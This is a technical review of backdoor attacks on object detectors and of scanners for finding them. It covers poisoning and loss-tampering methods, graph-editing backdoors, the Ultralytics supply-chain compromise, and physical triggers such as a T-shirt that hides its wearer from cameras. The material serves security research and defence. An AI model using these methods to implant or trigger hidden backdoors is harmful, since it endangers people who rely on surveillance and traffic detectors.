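A backdoor can have five kinds of effect: the detector can miss every object, miss one class, misclassify every object, misclassify one class as another, or report objects that are not there. For a detector with 20 classes, Lu and colleagues count 384 possible targets. The correct number seems to be 403, because there are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to turn one class into another, 20 classes to hide, and three effects that don't involve a chosen class. The same sum gives 6,403 for COCO's 80 classes.

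Lu and colleagues train a second network alongside the detector to produce a trigger for whichever effect the attacker requests, because a detector could hardly memorise thousands of unrelated triggers and stay accurate. They also break the effects down into two basic operations, removing a class and generating a class, so the detector only has to learn these operations and how they combine. Turning cars into people, for example, combines removing cars with generating people.

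| Detector and dataset | Clean mAP: honest / backdoored | Miss all | Miss one class | Misclassify all | One class as another | False objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 55.9 / 53.1 | 97.5 | 86.2 | 97.8 | 80.6 | 88.8 |
| DETR, VOC | 63.9 / 61.0 | 96.6 | 91.1 | 99.6 | 83.0 | 98.3 |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 40.0 / 38.1 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 95.6 | 52.2 | 50.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 31.9 / 29.2 | 97.1 | 54.1 | 98.9 | 58.0 | 98.1 |
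| DETR, COCO | 25.2 / 22.0 | 94.9 | 55.5 | 98.6 | 59.6 | 99.3 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 27.3 / 26.1 | 96.5 | 54.7 | 79.6 | 31.4 | 49.0 |

The last five columns give the ASR in percent. Making all objects disappear almost always worked. Effects on a chosen class were much less reliable on COCO, which has four times as many classes as VOC. Still, with Faster R-CNN on VOC, Lu and colleagues' method turned one class into another 80.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a version of BadNets that they extended to the same range of targets.

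The clean detectors in this experiment were weak. Its clean DETR scored 25.2 on COCO, while Cheng and colleagues' scored 39.9. A buyer who knew what DETR normally achieves would reject both the clean and the backdoored model from this experiment, and it isn't clear that the backdoor would reduce accuracy as little in a fully trained detector.

Lu and colleagues' attacker must also be able to alter the image between the camera and the detector, because the triggers are faint changes across the whole image. Someone who can only place an object in the street could not use these triggers.

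### Changing a finished model

A model file contains weights and, in many formats, a computational graph, the list of operations that turn an image into an output. An attacker who can edit the file can add operations to the graph without training the detector. *DeepPayload* (2021) did this to models already built into applications. It added a small network that detects the trigger while the original model runs as usual, and a switch that replaces the model's output when the trigger is detected. Otherwise the original output is unchanged, so clean accuracy should fall only when the small network detects a trigger that isn't there.

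HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI, demonstrated a related method called ShadowLogic. According to SecurityWeek, one example was a YOLO model that fails to detect a person when the trigger is present. HiddenLayer claims that such a backdoor survives fine-tuning, which is further training on the user's own data. This is plausible because fine-tuning normally changes the model's weights but not its list of operations.

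These backdoors are in one respect easier to find than those made by training. They add operations to the model file, so an inspector can look for them by comparing the file's graph with that of a clean copy of the same architecture. This comparison would not reveal a backdoor in a BadDet+ model, because only the weights differ.

### How practitioners obtain data and models

Researchers usually justify these attacks by pointing to outsourced training and downloaded models. *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026) presents a fictional story, with characters and a timeline, about a mushroom detector whose training has been outsourced. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), Ma, Li and colleagues showed that an attacker could implant a backdoor that hides a person wearing a particular T-shirt, either while training a model for someone else or by fine-tuning a pretrained one.

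Dunnett and colleagues claim that developers often outsource training, run it in the cloud or start from weights obtained elsewhere. They cite a survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who work with AI in industry answered at least part of its questionnaire. Almost half (48.1%) said they took models from third parties and fine-tuned them, and 24.3% said they used no third-party models. The 48.1% figure supports the claim about starting from weights obtained elsewhere, but it does not show how often companies pay a contractor to train a model.

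Reusing a pretrained model is risky because fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues' sign detector kept a weakened backdoor after retraining on Swedish signs, and Chan and colleagues also concluded that transfer learning could not entirely remove theirs.

Attackers had less access to the training data. Of the respondents, 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that it was public. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the deployed model's inputs. A data-poisoning attacker needs the first to implant a backdoor and the second to use it. Outsiders can easily reach a street camera's inputs, since anybody can walk past. Attackers could also poison public data, but 30.3% of respondents used none and another 20.4% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources. Of 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues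 considered, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, which was the least common range in the survey.

These figures suggest that a downloaded model is a more realistic route for a backdoor than a heavily poisoned dataset. However, the survey covered AI in general, and just over half of the respondents worked with inputs of at most 1,000 numbers, whereas a colour photograph of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600. Many respondents therefore probably did not work with photographs, and teams that build object detectors may reuse models more or less often than the average respondent. The sample also leaned towards Europe and North America, and the answers are three years old.

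### The Ultralytics compromise

Software packages are a third route for attackers. Of Grosse and colleagues' respondents, 88.8% used open-source code. In December 2024, an attacker compromised the Python package of Ultralytics, which develops several YOLO models, including YOLO26. The package had almost 60 million downloads, according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024).

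The attack came in two rounds. In the first, the attacker exploited a weakness in the automated process that builds the package and inserted malicious code into two releases. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first release was online for about 12 hours from 4 December and the second for about one hour. On 7 December the attacker uploaded two more releases directly to PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the attacker used an old access token that nobody had revoked.

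As far as investigators could tell, the malicious code did not put a backdoor into any detector. Three of the four releases installed a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. The other sent out the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. In *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) investigated reports that scanners had flagged several Ultralytics models as malicious. They concluded that these were false alarms and found no indication that the attacker had used a malicious model.

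The attacker could have used the same access to implant a backdoor, because their code ran on computers where people train detectors. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) had already shown, with image classifiers, that altered code for computing the loss can implant a backdoor while the user trains on their own clean data. The miner was soon noticed because Google's Colab service banned some users for suspected abuse. Altered loss code would slow training but would probably attract less attention. Removing the package would not repair a detector trained in the meantime, since the backdoor would be in its weights.

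*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* proposes a check for this kind of tampering. An expert builds, inspects and signs the computational graph for the training, including the loss. The user's software then compares the actual graph with the signed one at every training step. Extra terms in the loss require extra passes through the model, which appear as differences between the two graphs.

Investigators traced the attack with the help of PyPI's own records. Releases built through the project's normal process carry a signed statement of where they came from, and the second-round releases had none. Software that required such a statement would have rejected them but accepted the first-round releases, which came from the project's real build process after the attacker had tampered with it. PyPI advises developers to specify the exact version and checksum of every package they depend on,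 so that a new malicious release is not installed automatically.

The Ultralytics case confirms that attackers can reach the software used to make detectors, but not that anyone has used a backdoored detector against a real victim. Researchers built all the backdoored detectors described above. Grosse and colleagues mention earlier reports of poisoning in practice but don't link them to object detection. Incident reports may well miss attacks that use backdoored detectors, because a detector that overlooks one person once appears to have made an ordinary mistake.

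## How well implanted backdoors work

Published success rates for backdoors in object detectors range from almost 0% to 100%. They vary because the attacks and detectors differ, but also because researchers count successes differently and many test only edited images, not real objects in front of a camera.

### What counts as a success

Dunnett and colleagues measure the attack success rate (ASR) by putting the trigger on one object at a time. They count a misclassification attack as successful if the detector reports the attacker's class for that object, and a disappearance attack as successful if the detector does not report the object's true class. A box counts as a report of the object only if its IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5.

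The rule for misclassification does not account for the duplicate boxes that BadDet+ was designed to suppress. Suppose a detector returns two boxes around a triggered stop sign, one labeled "speed limit" with a confidence of 0.92 and one labeled "stop" with a confidence of 0.85. This counts as a success in the ASR, even though the detector still reports the stop sign.

Dunnett and colleagues therefore added the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports under their correct class. If the detector reports ten triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs but also reports six of them as stop signs, the ASR is 100% and the TDR is 60%, and the attack has replaced the true class on only four. The share of objects on which an attack replaces the true class can't exceed 100% minus the TDR.

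Neither measure records which of the two boxes has the higher confidence. Software that keeps only the most confident box in each place would ignore the "stop" box in the example, so an attack with a high TDR could still work against some systems.

For disappearance attacks, the ASR is 100% minus the TDR. The ASR's weaknesses include counting a person as having disappeared when the detector reports them as a dog or places their box badly.

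### Why mAP is a poor measure of disappearance

Luo and colleagues judged their disappearance attack by how far mAP fell on triggered images. A fall shows that the output got worse, but not that objects disappeared. Extra boxes lower precision, and therefore mAP, even if the detector still finds every object.

For example, in an image with two people, a clean detector returns two correct boxes and has an average precision of 1. A backdoored detector returns eight "person" boxes, of which only the fourth and eighth, in order of confidence, are correct. Its precision is 1/4 at a recall of 1/2 and 2/8 at a recall of 1, so its average precision is 0.25. The score falls by three quarters even though the detector still finds both people.

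Dunnett and colleagues saw this happen when they repeated Luo and colleagues' attack. The backdoored detectors often put duplicate boxes around an object or phantom boxes near it, probably because the attack shrinks the annotated boxes to zero width and height instead of deleting them. The table compares the two measures for this attack and for BadDet+ on COCO. FCOS is a one-stage detector, and DINO is a successor to DETR.

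| Detector | Luo and colleagues: triggered mAP | Luo and colleagues: ASR (%) | BadDet+: triggered mAP | BadDet+: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 4.9 | 28.7 | 0.3 | 97.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.8 | 44.4 | 0.1 | 98.5 |
| DINO | 0.2 | 97.9 | 0.9 | 97.6 |

FCOS still found more than 70% of the triggered objects, although its mAP of 4.9 looks like near-total failure. For Faster R-CNN, the mAP of 3.8 is lower than the 10.6 in Luo and colleagues' own paper, so by their measure the repeated attack was at least as strong as the original. The mAP test puts a trigger on every object and the ASR test on one at a time, but this difference probably does not explain such a large gap between the two measures.

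mAP can also hide a successful attack, as it did when Chan and colleagues made people disappear.

### Earlier attacks, measured again

Dunnett and colleagues also repeated Chan and colleagues' regional misclassification attack on COCO, this time measuring the TDR as well. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | BadDet: ASR | BadDet: TDR | BadDet+: ASR | BadDet+: TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5 | 75.9 | 99.3 | 2.8 |
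| Faster R-CNN | 99.5 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 3.2 |
| DINO | 99.3 | 58.3 | 97.3 | 1.5 |

The older attack is almost perfect on all three detectors when judged by ASR alone. When judged by both measures together, it replaced the true class on about 24% of the objects with FCOS, 55% with Faster R-CNN and 41% with DINO. BadDet+ did so on more than 95% with every detector.

The ASR of 99.5% for Faster R-CNN is far above the 62.8% that Chan and colleagues originally reported. Chan and colleagues blamed their weaker result on COCO's many small objects. Dunnett and colleagues left out objects whose shorter side was under 40 pixels, which is one likely reason for their higher ASR but also means that their figures don't cover every object in a typical COCO image.

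The results for attacks that make any triggered object disappear varied much more between detectors. Each cell gives the ASR, with the mAP on clean images in brackets.

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | (39.2) | (37.0) | (50.4) |
| Luo and colleagues | 28.7 (37.6) | 44.4 (20.4) | 97.9 (41.6) |
| The same, with boxes deleted instead of shrunk | 35.1 (37.3) | 39.7 (36.6) | 97.4 (38.0) |
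| Cheng and colleagues | 33.4 (35.3) | 38.2 (35.7) | 32.2 (44.1) |
| BadDet+ | 97.0 (38.0) | 98.5 (36.1) | 97.6 (44.4) |

In a repeat of Luo and colleagues' attack, 28.7% of the objects disappeared with FCOS and 97.9% with DINO. The attack also cut Faster R-CNN's mAP on clean images from 37.0 to 20.4, whereas Luo and colleagues had reported a loss of only half a point. This large difference suggests that the repeat did not closely reproduce the original training, so its attack success rate for Faster R-CNN may not measure the attack fairly.

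DINO was easy to backdoor but lost a lot of clean accuracy. The attack with the 97.9% success rate lowered it by almost nine points, and BadDet+ lowered it by six. Dunnett and colleagues are broadly correct that BadDet+ does no more damage than existing methods, but a buyer who knew that DINO normally scores about 50 would have reason to ask about a model that scored 44.

### Whether altering the data is enough

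Dunnett and colleagues conclude that altering the training data alone does not reliably implant a strong backdoor, and that an attacker also needs to change the training loss. Their results support this for FCOS and Faster R-CNN. With these detectors, Chan and colleagues' attack still left duplicate boxes even when every eligible image was poisoned. Higher poisoning rates raised the ASR of Luo and colleagues' attack, but never to that of BadDet+, and they lowered clean accuracy.

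Their other results include clear exceptions. On the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street photographs, Chan and colleagues' misclassification attack on YOLOv5 had an ASR of 96.6% and a TDR of 3.1%. BadDet+ did worse on both measures, with 92.0% and 7.5%. Against DINO on the same dataset, Chan and colleagues' attack had an ASR of 94.1% and a TDR of 5.8%, and it lowered clean mAP by only about one point. Disappearance attacks could also work by changing only the data. When Dunnett and colleagues deleted the annotations of triggered signs, DINO missed 94.4% of such signs, and its clean mAP fell by three points.

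The poisoning rates also differed. BadDet+ used 50%, while the older attacks used the rates from their original papers. The paper is unclear about the rate the older attacks need. According to an appendix, Chan and colleagues' attack works on DINO and YOLOv5 only above 50%, but in the main results it works on both, apparently at the original 30%.

Dunnett and colleagues attribute the exceptions to how detectors learn. FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several predictions to each object during training, so some predictions can keep the true class while others learn the false one. They write that DINO and YOLO match only one prediction to each object, so the false annotation acts entirely on that prediction. This explanation fits DINO better than YOLOv5, which needs NMS to remove duplicates, but it does not account for DINO's TDR of 58.3% on COCO. They add that YOLOv5's loss heavily penalises even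 a modest score for the true class once an attacker has changed the annotation, which may be the better explanation for YOLOv5.

Disappearance attacks are usually harder than misclassification attacks. This may be because a detector makes so many background predictions that a few hidden objects add little to what it learns about background. In a misclassification attack, each altered object still has a box and contributes to the loss in the normal way.

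It is therefore fair to call the attack "unreliable" when the attacker does not know which detector the user will train. The stronger statement in the same appendix, that disappearance attacks need control over training to be effective, contradicts the paper's own results for DINO.

### From edited images to photographed signs

In all the tests above, software pasted the trigger into the image, but Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used real objects as triggers in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors in the Physical World*. They attached the triggers to traffic signs and vehicles and filmed them from moving cars and drones. Their *drive by fly by* dataset covers more than 40 scenarios with four kinds of trigger.

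Videos on the project's website show a detector reporting a give-way sign and an 80 km/h sign as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. In other videos, on the page *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, the detector misses stop signs and T-junction signs. The videos show that the attack can work outdoors, but they are chosen examples and so are weak evidence of how often it works.

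According to Dunnett and colleagues, Doan and colleagues found that a backdoor trained on pasted triggers works less well with physical ones. Doan's team responded with MORPHING, an attack designed to carry over to the real world. Dunnett and colleagues used that team's pictures of real signs to test BadDet+ and several earlier attacks. They trained each detector on edited images, then tested it on other edited images and on photographs of signs with a physical trigger. The table gives the ASR for disappearance, averaged over three fixed trigger placements, with edited images first and photographs second.

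| Detector | BadDet+ | Luo and colleagues | The same, with boxes deleted | MORPHING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8 / 59.6 | 61.9 / 15.4 | 59.0 / 14.5 | 13.2 / 15.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9 / 62.0 | 4.0 / 0.5 | 4.2 / 0.5 | 12.9 / 7.7 |
| DINO | 97.8 / 85.2 | 28.0 / 27.1 | 94.4 / 70.3 | 64.3 / 54.9 |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0 / 65.6 | 65.3 / 38.1 | 65.1 / 35.5 | 54.4 / 50.7 |

BadDet+ was the strongest attack in both tests, but with FCOS its success rate fell from 94% to 60%, meaning the detector still found four signs in ten. The abstract's claim of superior transfer to the physical world is true only in comparison with the other attacks.

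The photographs also came from a different collection than the training images, so the physical trigger may not be the only cause of the fall. But a detector would normally miss more signs in an unfamiliar setting, and each miss counts as a success for the attack even if the trigger didn't cause it. The 60% may therefore overstate the trigger's effect.

MORPHING had a lower ASR on the edited images, but lost less of it on the photographs. For misclassification, its ASR was higher on the photographs than on the edited images, rising from 60.0% to 76.7% with FCOS and from 22.3% to 42.1% with DINO. This is some evidence that MORPHING helps with the problem Doan and colleagues designed it for. The comparison may understate its performance, because Dunnett and colleagues had to adapt its disappearance version to hide signs of every class.

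The TDR also rose on real signs, which is worse for the attacker. With FCOS, BadDet+ still had a misclassification ASR of 85.2% on the photographs, but its TDR rose from 6.8% to 44.4%. Chan and colleagues' attack on Faster R-CNN had an ASR of 94.1% and a TDR of 99.0%, so the detector reported the false class on most signs and the correct class on almost all of them. Judged by ASR alone, this would be one of the most successful physical attacks in the comparison.

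### Where the trigger appears, and how large

An attacker who puts an object in the street cannot fix its exact position or size in the image. Liu and colleagues found that a detector can learn a trigger's position as well as its pattern. They trained DETR to call every object in an image a person when a small patch appeared in the top left corner. They then moved the patch to 144 positions across the image and averaged the attack success rate. For patches between 10 and 40 pixels wide, in images of 640 by 640 pixels, the average was only about 4%. Within 80 pixels of the corner, it ranged from 12.8% for the smallest patch to 51.3% for one 50 pixels wide.

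Size had a similar effect. A patch 50 pixels wide activated the backdoor 87% of the time at the position and size used in training, and less often when Liu and colleagues enlarged or shrank it. They ran all these tests on edited images. DETOUR, the attack they built in response, uses a real mug as its trigger, and they report 70.81% greater success on their measure of position. They photographed the mug from several angles and edited it into images, which reproduces its changing shape but not the light, blur and shadow of a mug that is in the scene.

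Dunnett and colleagues found the same sensitivity to size in Cheng and colleagues' clean-label attack. On Faster R-CNN, the attack made 61.8% of the objects disappear when the trigger had a fixed size, as in the original experiments, but only 38.2% when the trigger scaled with the object, as it would in front of a camera. Its success dropped similarly with FCOS and DINO. A version of the attack adapted to varying sizes avoided this drop, with an ASR ranging from 55% with FCOS to 80% with DINO.

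In the tests on traffic signs, most attacks succeeded less often when the trigger was placed at a random position on the sign than at a fixed one, even though Dunnett and colleagues had trained separate detectors for random placement. The success rate of Luo and colleagues' attack on YOLOv5 fell from 65.3% to 22.6%. The rate for BadDet+ fell less, from 93.0% to 87.1%.

Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) found in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* that backdoors with a fixed-size trigger did poorly outside the laboratory mainly because of distance. They also found that changes in the trigger's appearance, such as from lighting, could break its link with the false annotation.

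### A T-shirt in front of a camera

The most detailed physical test of a disappearance attack is in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, by Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025). They trained detectors to miss anyone wearing a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on the front, bought online for about $3.50. They then used a mobile phone to film volunteers in single, unedited shots. None of the people who wore the shirt in these test videos had appeared in the training images.

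To backdoor three one-stage detectors (YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet), the researchers altered only the training data. Photographs of people in the shirt made up about 3% of the training set. The table shows the average ASR (%) over 16 of the videos.

| Setting | Distance (m) | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small room | 1–2 | 90.5 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Corridor, partly backlit | 0–5 | 98.1 | 100 | 91.4 |
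| Camera moving around the person | 0–1 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Open space outdoors | 0–7 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| Car park entrance, dark to bright | 0–8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sports ground with more than ten people | 1–10 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 |

In two more videos, shot indoors in a crowd unaware of the experiment, the ASR was 100% for all three detectors. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell by 0.05 points for YOLOv3 and rose slightly for the others, and the average precision for people changed by less than a point for each detector. A buyer who checked each class separately would have found nothing wrong with the class under attack, unlike a buyer of Gu and colleagues' sign detector.

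These results also weaken the claim that an attacker must control the training to make objects disappear from a detector's output. Three detectors learned the backdoor from altered data, and the share of data altered was far below the 50% in BadDet+. However, Ma and colleagues' attacker had an easier task than Luo and colleagues' attacker, since the detector had to miss only one class of object and only with one kind of shirt.

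Poisoned data alone did not hide people well from Faster R-CNN. Ma and colleagues also had to change the detector's loss function, after which the average ASR reached up to 94% with the same images. They attribute the detector's resistance to its two stages, but Dunnett and colleagues' results suggest that this is at most part of the reason, because FCOS has only one stage and resisted data poisoning about as well. When the attacker instead backdoored a pretrained CenterNet and the user retrained it to add new classes, the average ASR was 78%.

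The success rates near 100% are calculated per frame, which makes the evidence look larger than it is. The 17 main videos contain about 11,400 frames but last only 190 seconds in total, and at 60 frames per second each frame is nearly identical to the next. The results come from a small number of scenes, which one team filmed with one kind of shirt at distances of up to ten metres.

The ASR also seems to leave out frames in which the bear was not visible. In two of the videos, the person faces away from the camera for part of the time, and Ma and colleagues write that the detectors found the person whenever the bear was out of view. They still report an ASR of 100% for CenterNet in both, which is possible only if those frames do not count. In a seventeenth video, people walked away from the camera, and the person in the shirt went undetected in only 0.75% of frames. They excluded this video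 from the averages because the trigger was not visible. Leaving out such frames is a reasonable way to measure the backdoor, but someone who wanted to walk past a surveillance camera undetected would have to keep facing it.

In the same videos, some people wore the same shirt in other colours, including colours absent from the training images. Ma and colleagues say the detectors generally found these people, which is some evidence that the misses were not ordinary detection failures.

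A thermal camera records heat, not colour, so a printed shirt would not work as a trigger. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin et al., 2024) tested triggers that differ in temperature, using a thermal camera at a traffic intersection and in a car park. The highest attack success rate (ASR) in these tests was 98.38%, almost the same as the paper's best result on benchmark datasets. Success depended strongly on the trigger's temperature, which an attacker would have to control on site.

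### Two objects as the trigger

In *CIS-BA*, the trigger is a spatial relation, a person holding an umbrella overhead, and it is meant to make the detector either miss the person or report a stop sign. The researchers filmed nine videos of real people with real umbrellas.

In six videos with a steady pose, filmed at distances of 1 to 17 metres and in different light, the average ASR was between 98.8% and 99.7% for YOLOv3 and YOLOv8. The lowest result was 95.7%, when the person turned in a full circle. In three further videos, where people moved the umbrella around, the averages were between 95.4% and 98.0%. A relation between two boxes stays much the same as the light changes or the person turns, which could explain why this attack held up better than those with a trigger on a sign.

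The tables include no results for a detector without a backdoor on these videos, but frames in which people held the umbrella in a position outside the attacker's definition can serve as a rough control. The detectors missed people in 0% to 4.5% of those frames, depending on the video. A detector without a backdoor would also hardly ever label a person as a stop sign. Ordinary errors are therefore unlikely to explain the high ASRs. However, *CIS-BA* does not report a TDR, so some of the people labeled as stop signs may also have had a correct box.

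The backdoor also activated when it should not have. The false trigger rate stated in the text is no more than 3.92%, but this is an average over three videos. In the video with a different umbrella, YOLOv8 reported a stop sign in 11.0% of the frames that did not meet the definition of the trigger. Most of these errors occurred when the pose was close to the boundary the attacker set.

A larger problem for the attacker is that people often carry umbrellas, so the trigger appears in ordinary images. The researchers found it already present in 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images, or 1.5%. If it is equally common in COCO's 5,000 validation images, about 75 of them activate the backdoor. The mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell by less than one point, which is too little to clearly reveal the backdoor. But a buyer who looked at the detections on a rainy street would see that the model was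 missing people, and the error would soon appear in use. A backdoor with such a common trigger barely meets the condition that the model behaves normally on ordinary images.

*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also uses interactions between objects as the trigger. It exploits non-maximum suppression to make the detector misclassify, misplace or miss objects, or detect ones that aren't there. Huo and colleagues report that the attack remains effective in physical environments.

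### Why the physical results differ

BadDet+ hid about 60% of photographed signs from FCOS, while the T-shirt and the umbrella hid people in almost every frame. The detectors and objects differ, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the training photographs and the relative size of the trigger probably matter too. Ma and colleagues and *CIS-BA* trained on photographs that contained the real trigger, whereas Dunnett and colleagues trained on photographs with the trigger pasted in. A shirt or an umbrella also takes up much of what the camera sees of a person, while the trigger in the sign experiments covered only a small part of the sign.

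The effect of a given attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how a system uses its detector. A car sees a sign in many successive frames and may need only a few detections to react. If the detector missed a sign in 60% of frames and the misses were independent, it would miss the sign in ten frames running about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). If it missed the sign in 99% of frames, that figure would be about 90%. Real misses are not independent, because the angle and light change little from one frame to the next. A backdoor that works in 60% of frames may therefore hide some signs throughout the car's approach and others hardly at all.

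## Checking a detector for a backdoor before it is used

A company that has bought or downloaded a detector has the finished model and usually a few clean images, but no training data and no example of the trigger. Since an accuracy test on clean images will not reveal a backdoor, the company has to search for the trigger or look for traces the backdoor left in the model when it was implanted.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, began the TrojAI programme in 2020, and much of the research on this problem came out of it. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations often take models from vendors or public repositories and cannot see how they were made.

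The fastest approach is weight analysis. An inspector collects many models already known to be clean or backdoored, computes statistics of their weights and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can then check a new model in seconds, without any images. Weight analysis works best on small models that resemble the examples, but detectors are large (Faster R-CNN has about 44 million weights). *ODSCAN* reports that the best weight analysis had a ROC-AUC of only 0.694 in the harder of TrojAI's two object-detection rounds. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

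### Trigger inversion

In trigger inversion, the inspector picks an error, such as classifying stop signs as speed-limit signs, and searches for a small pattern that causes it in many images. The method comes from image classification, where Neural Cleanse (2019) is the best-known version.

The pattern consists of colours, p, and a mask, m. For each pixel, the mask holds a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern covers the photograph. The altered image is

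φ(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Where m is 0, the photograph stays as it was, and where m is 1, only the pattern is visible. The inspector looks for the m and p that

minimise: average of L(f(φ(x)), t) over the clean images + β · Σ m

Here t is the target class and L is a loss that shrinks as the model f becomes more confident in t. The sum Σ m measures how much of the image the pattern covers, and β sets the penalty for covering more. The search goes as follows:

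1. Choose a victim class and a target class, and take the clean images that show the victim class.
2. Start with a random pattern and mask, add them to every image and run the model.
3. Calculate how a slight change to each value in m and p would affect the total, and move all the values in the direction that lowers it. Training uses the same calculation, but there the weights change and the images stay fixed.
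4. Repeat until the pattern reliably produces the target class or stops improving, and note its size.
5. Do this for every other pair of classes, and flag the model if one pair needs a much smaller pattern than the rest.

The pattern's size matters because almost any model will give a wrong answer if the pattern hides enough of the object. Suppose that for most pairs of classes, changing the label from one to the other takes a pattern of 400 to 600 pixels, but 30 pixels are enough to make the model label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. That suggests someone trained the model to make this switch when it sees a small pattern.

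### Why detectors are harder to search

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of classes, from 90 for ten classes to 6,320 for COCO's 80. An image classifier has the same problem, but it returns only one answer per image. SSD, a one-stage detector, produces 8,732 boxes for an image of 300 by 300 pixels before it discards the weak and duplicate ones. About two billion boxes would fit into such an image. The trigger could be in any of them and the false detection in any other, so an exhaustive search would have to try every combination for every target class.

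The final filtering also makes the search harder, because the confidence cutoff and non-maximum suppression (NMS) either keep a box or delete it. A slight change to the pattern usually leaves the final list of boxes unchanged, so the list doesn't show how to adjust the pattern. Scanners for detectors therefore work on the boxes before filtering.

*Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared a backdoored detector's boxes with and without the real trigger. In one model, 84 boxes overlapped the victim object, but the trigger raised the confidence in the target class for only about ten of them. A search for the trigger that averages the loss over all 84 is therefore guided mostly by boxes that the backdoor does not affect.

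For disappearance attacks, the average loss can be misleading in the opposite way. About 85% of the boxes around one object already counted as background without any trigger, so the average loss was low from the start, although the detector still found the object through the remaining boxes. In another model, the loss fell below 0.1 while the attack success rate stayed at zero.

When Shen and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to detectors without correcting for this, it classified 58% of the TrojAI models correctly, little better than chance. It was also slow, taking an average of 167 hours for each Faster R-CNN model trained on COCO in tests by Cheng and colleagues.

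### Django

Django was the first trigger-inversion scanner designed for detectors. It needs access to the weights and ten clean images per class.

Django first shortens the list of possible pairs of victim and target classes. A backdoored model is often slightly biased towards the target class when given a victim object, even without the trigger. Django runs clean images of each class through the model and records the five highest-ranked classes for every box. It keeps a pair only if the possible target class appears in at least half of these predictions. On COCO, this cut the average number of pairs from 6,320 to 93.

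Django then gives each box its own weight in the loss. The weight follows a bell curve over the box's confidence in the target class, and boxes that overlap the object more closely get more weight. Suppose three boxes have confidences of 0.0000000001, 0.08 and 0.9 in the target class. Their losses are about 23, 2.5 and 0.1, so the first box would dominate a plain average, even though the trigger will probably never change it. The bell curve gives more weight to boxes like the second, which the search can still change, than to boxes like the third, which has already changed. The curve's centre starts at a confidence of 0.1 and moves up as the search proceeds, while the curve narrows.

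Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 models from TrojAI, about half of them backdoored. The models covered three designs (SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR) and three kinds of image (COCO photographs, aerial photographs and synthetic traffic scenes). The ROC-AUC ranged from 0.875 to 1.00, depending on the design and the images. A scan took between 4 and 35 minutes on average, whereas Neural Cleanse had not finished after an hour. In a smaller test with eight models of each design, removing the bell curve lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.75 for all three designs.

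Django covers only misclassification and disappearance, and it assumes that the trigger is a fixed polygon that affects a particular class.

### ODSCAN

ODSCAN, which the same group at Purdue University published in 2024, also covers phantom objects and boxes that move away from the real object. It treats the background as another class so that it can search for all of these in the same way. A disappearing person is then a change from "person" to background, and a phantom person is a change from background to "person". A shifted box combines the two, because the box around the real person becomes background and a background box next to it becomes "person".

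ODSCAN also starts with a shortlist. It puts random patches on and around the objects in the clean images and keeps the five pairs of classes with the highest average score for the wrong class. For each pair, it first adjusts the pattern for 20 rounds to push all the relevant boxes towards the target class. After that, some boxes usually have slightly higher confidence in that class than the rest. For ten more rounds, ODSCAN weights each box by this confidence, so the search concentrates on those boxes.

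Some backdoors react only to a trigger of exactly the right form, but an unrestricted search for the trigger tends to produce scattered pixels. ODSCAN therefore confines the pattern to a polygon inside a small square and adjusts the polygon's outline and colours.

A pattern that causes errors does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because a suitable patch can also change the class that a clean detector predicts in more than half of the images. ODSCAN flags a model only if the pattern works in at least 60% of the images and the detector's confidence in the wrong class is at least 0.8. Cheng and colleagues based the confidence threshold on only five recovered triggers, which had an average confidence above 0.95, and five patches that fooled clean models, which averaged 0.8.

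In its main test, ODSCAN flagged 123 of 129 backdoored models and 8 of 136 clean ones, an accuracy of 94.7%. Four trigger-inversion methods adapted from image classification had accuracies of 56% to 62%. A scan with ODSCAN took about seven minutes on average, while three of the four older methods took around 50 hours. The paper is inconsistent about the total number of models across all its experiments, giving 694 in the abstract and 594 in the introduction.

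### The TrojAI rounds

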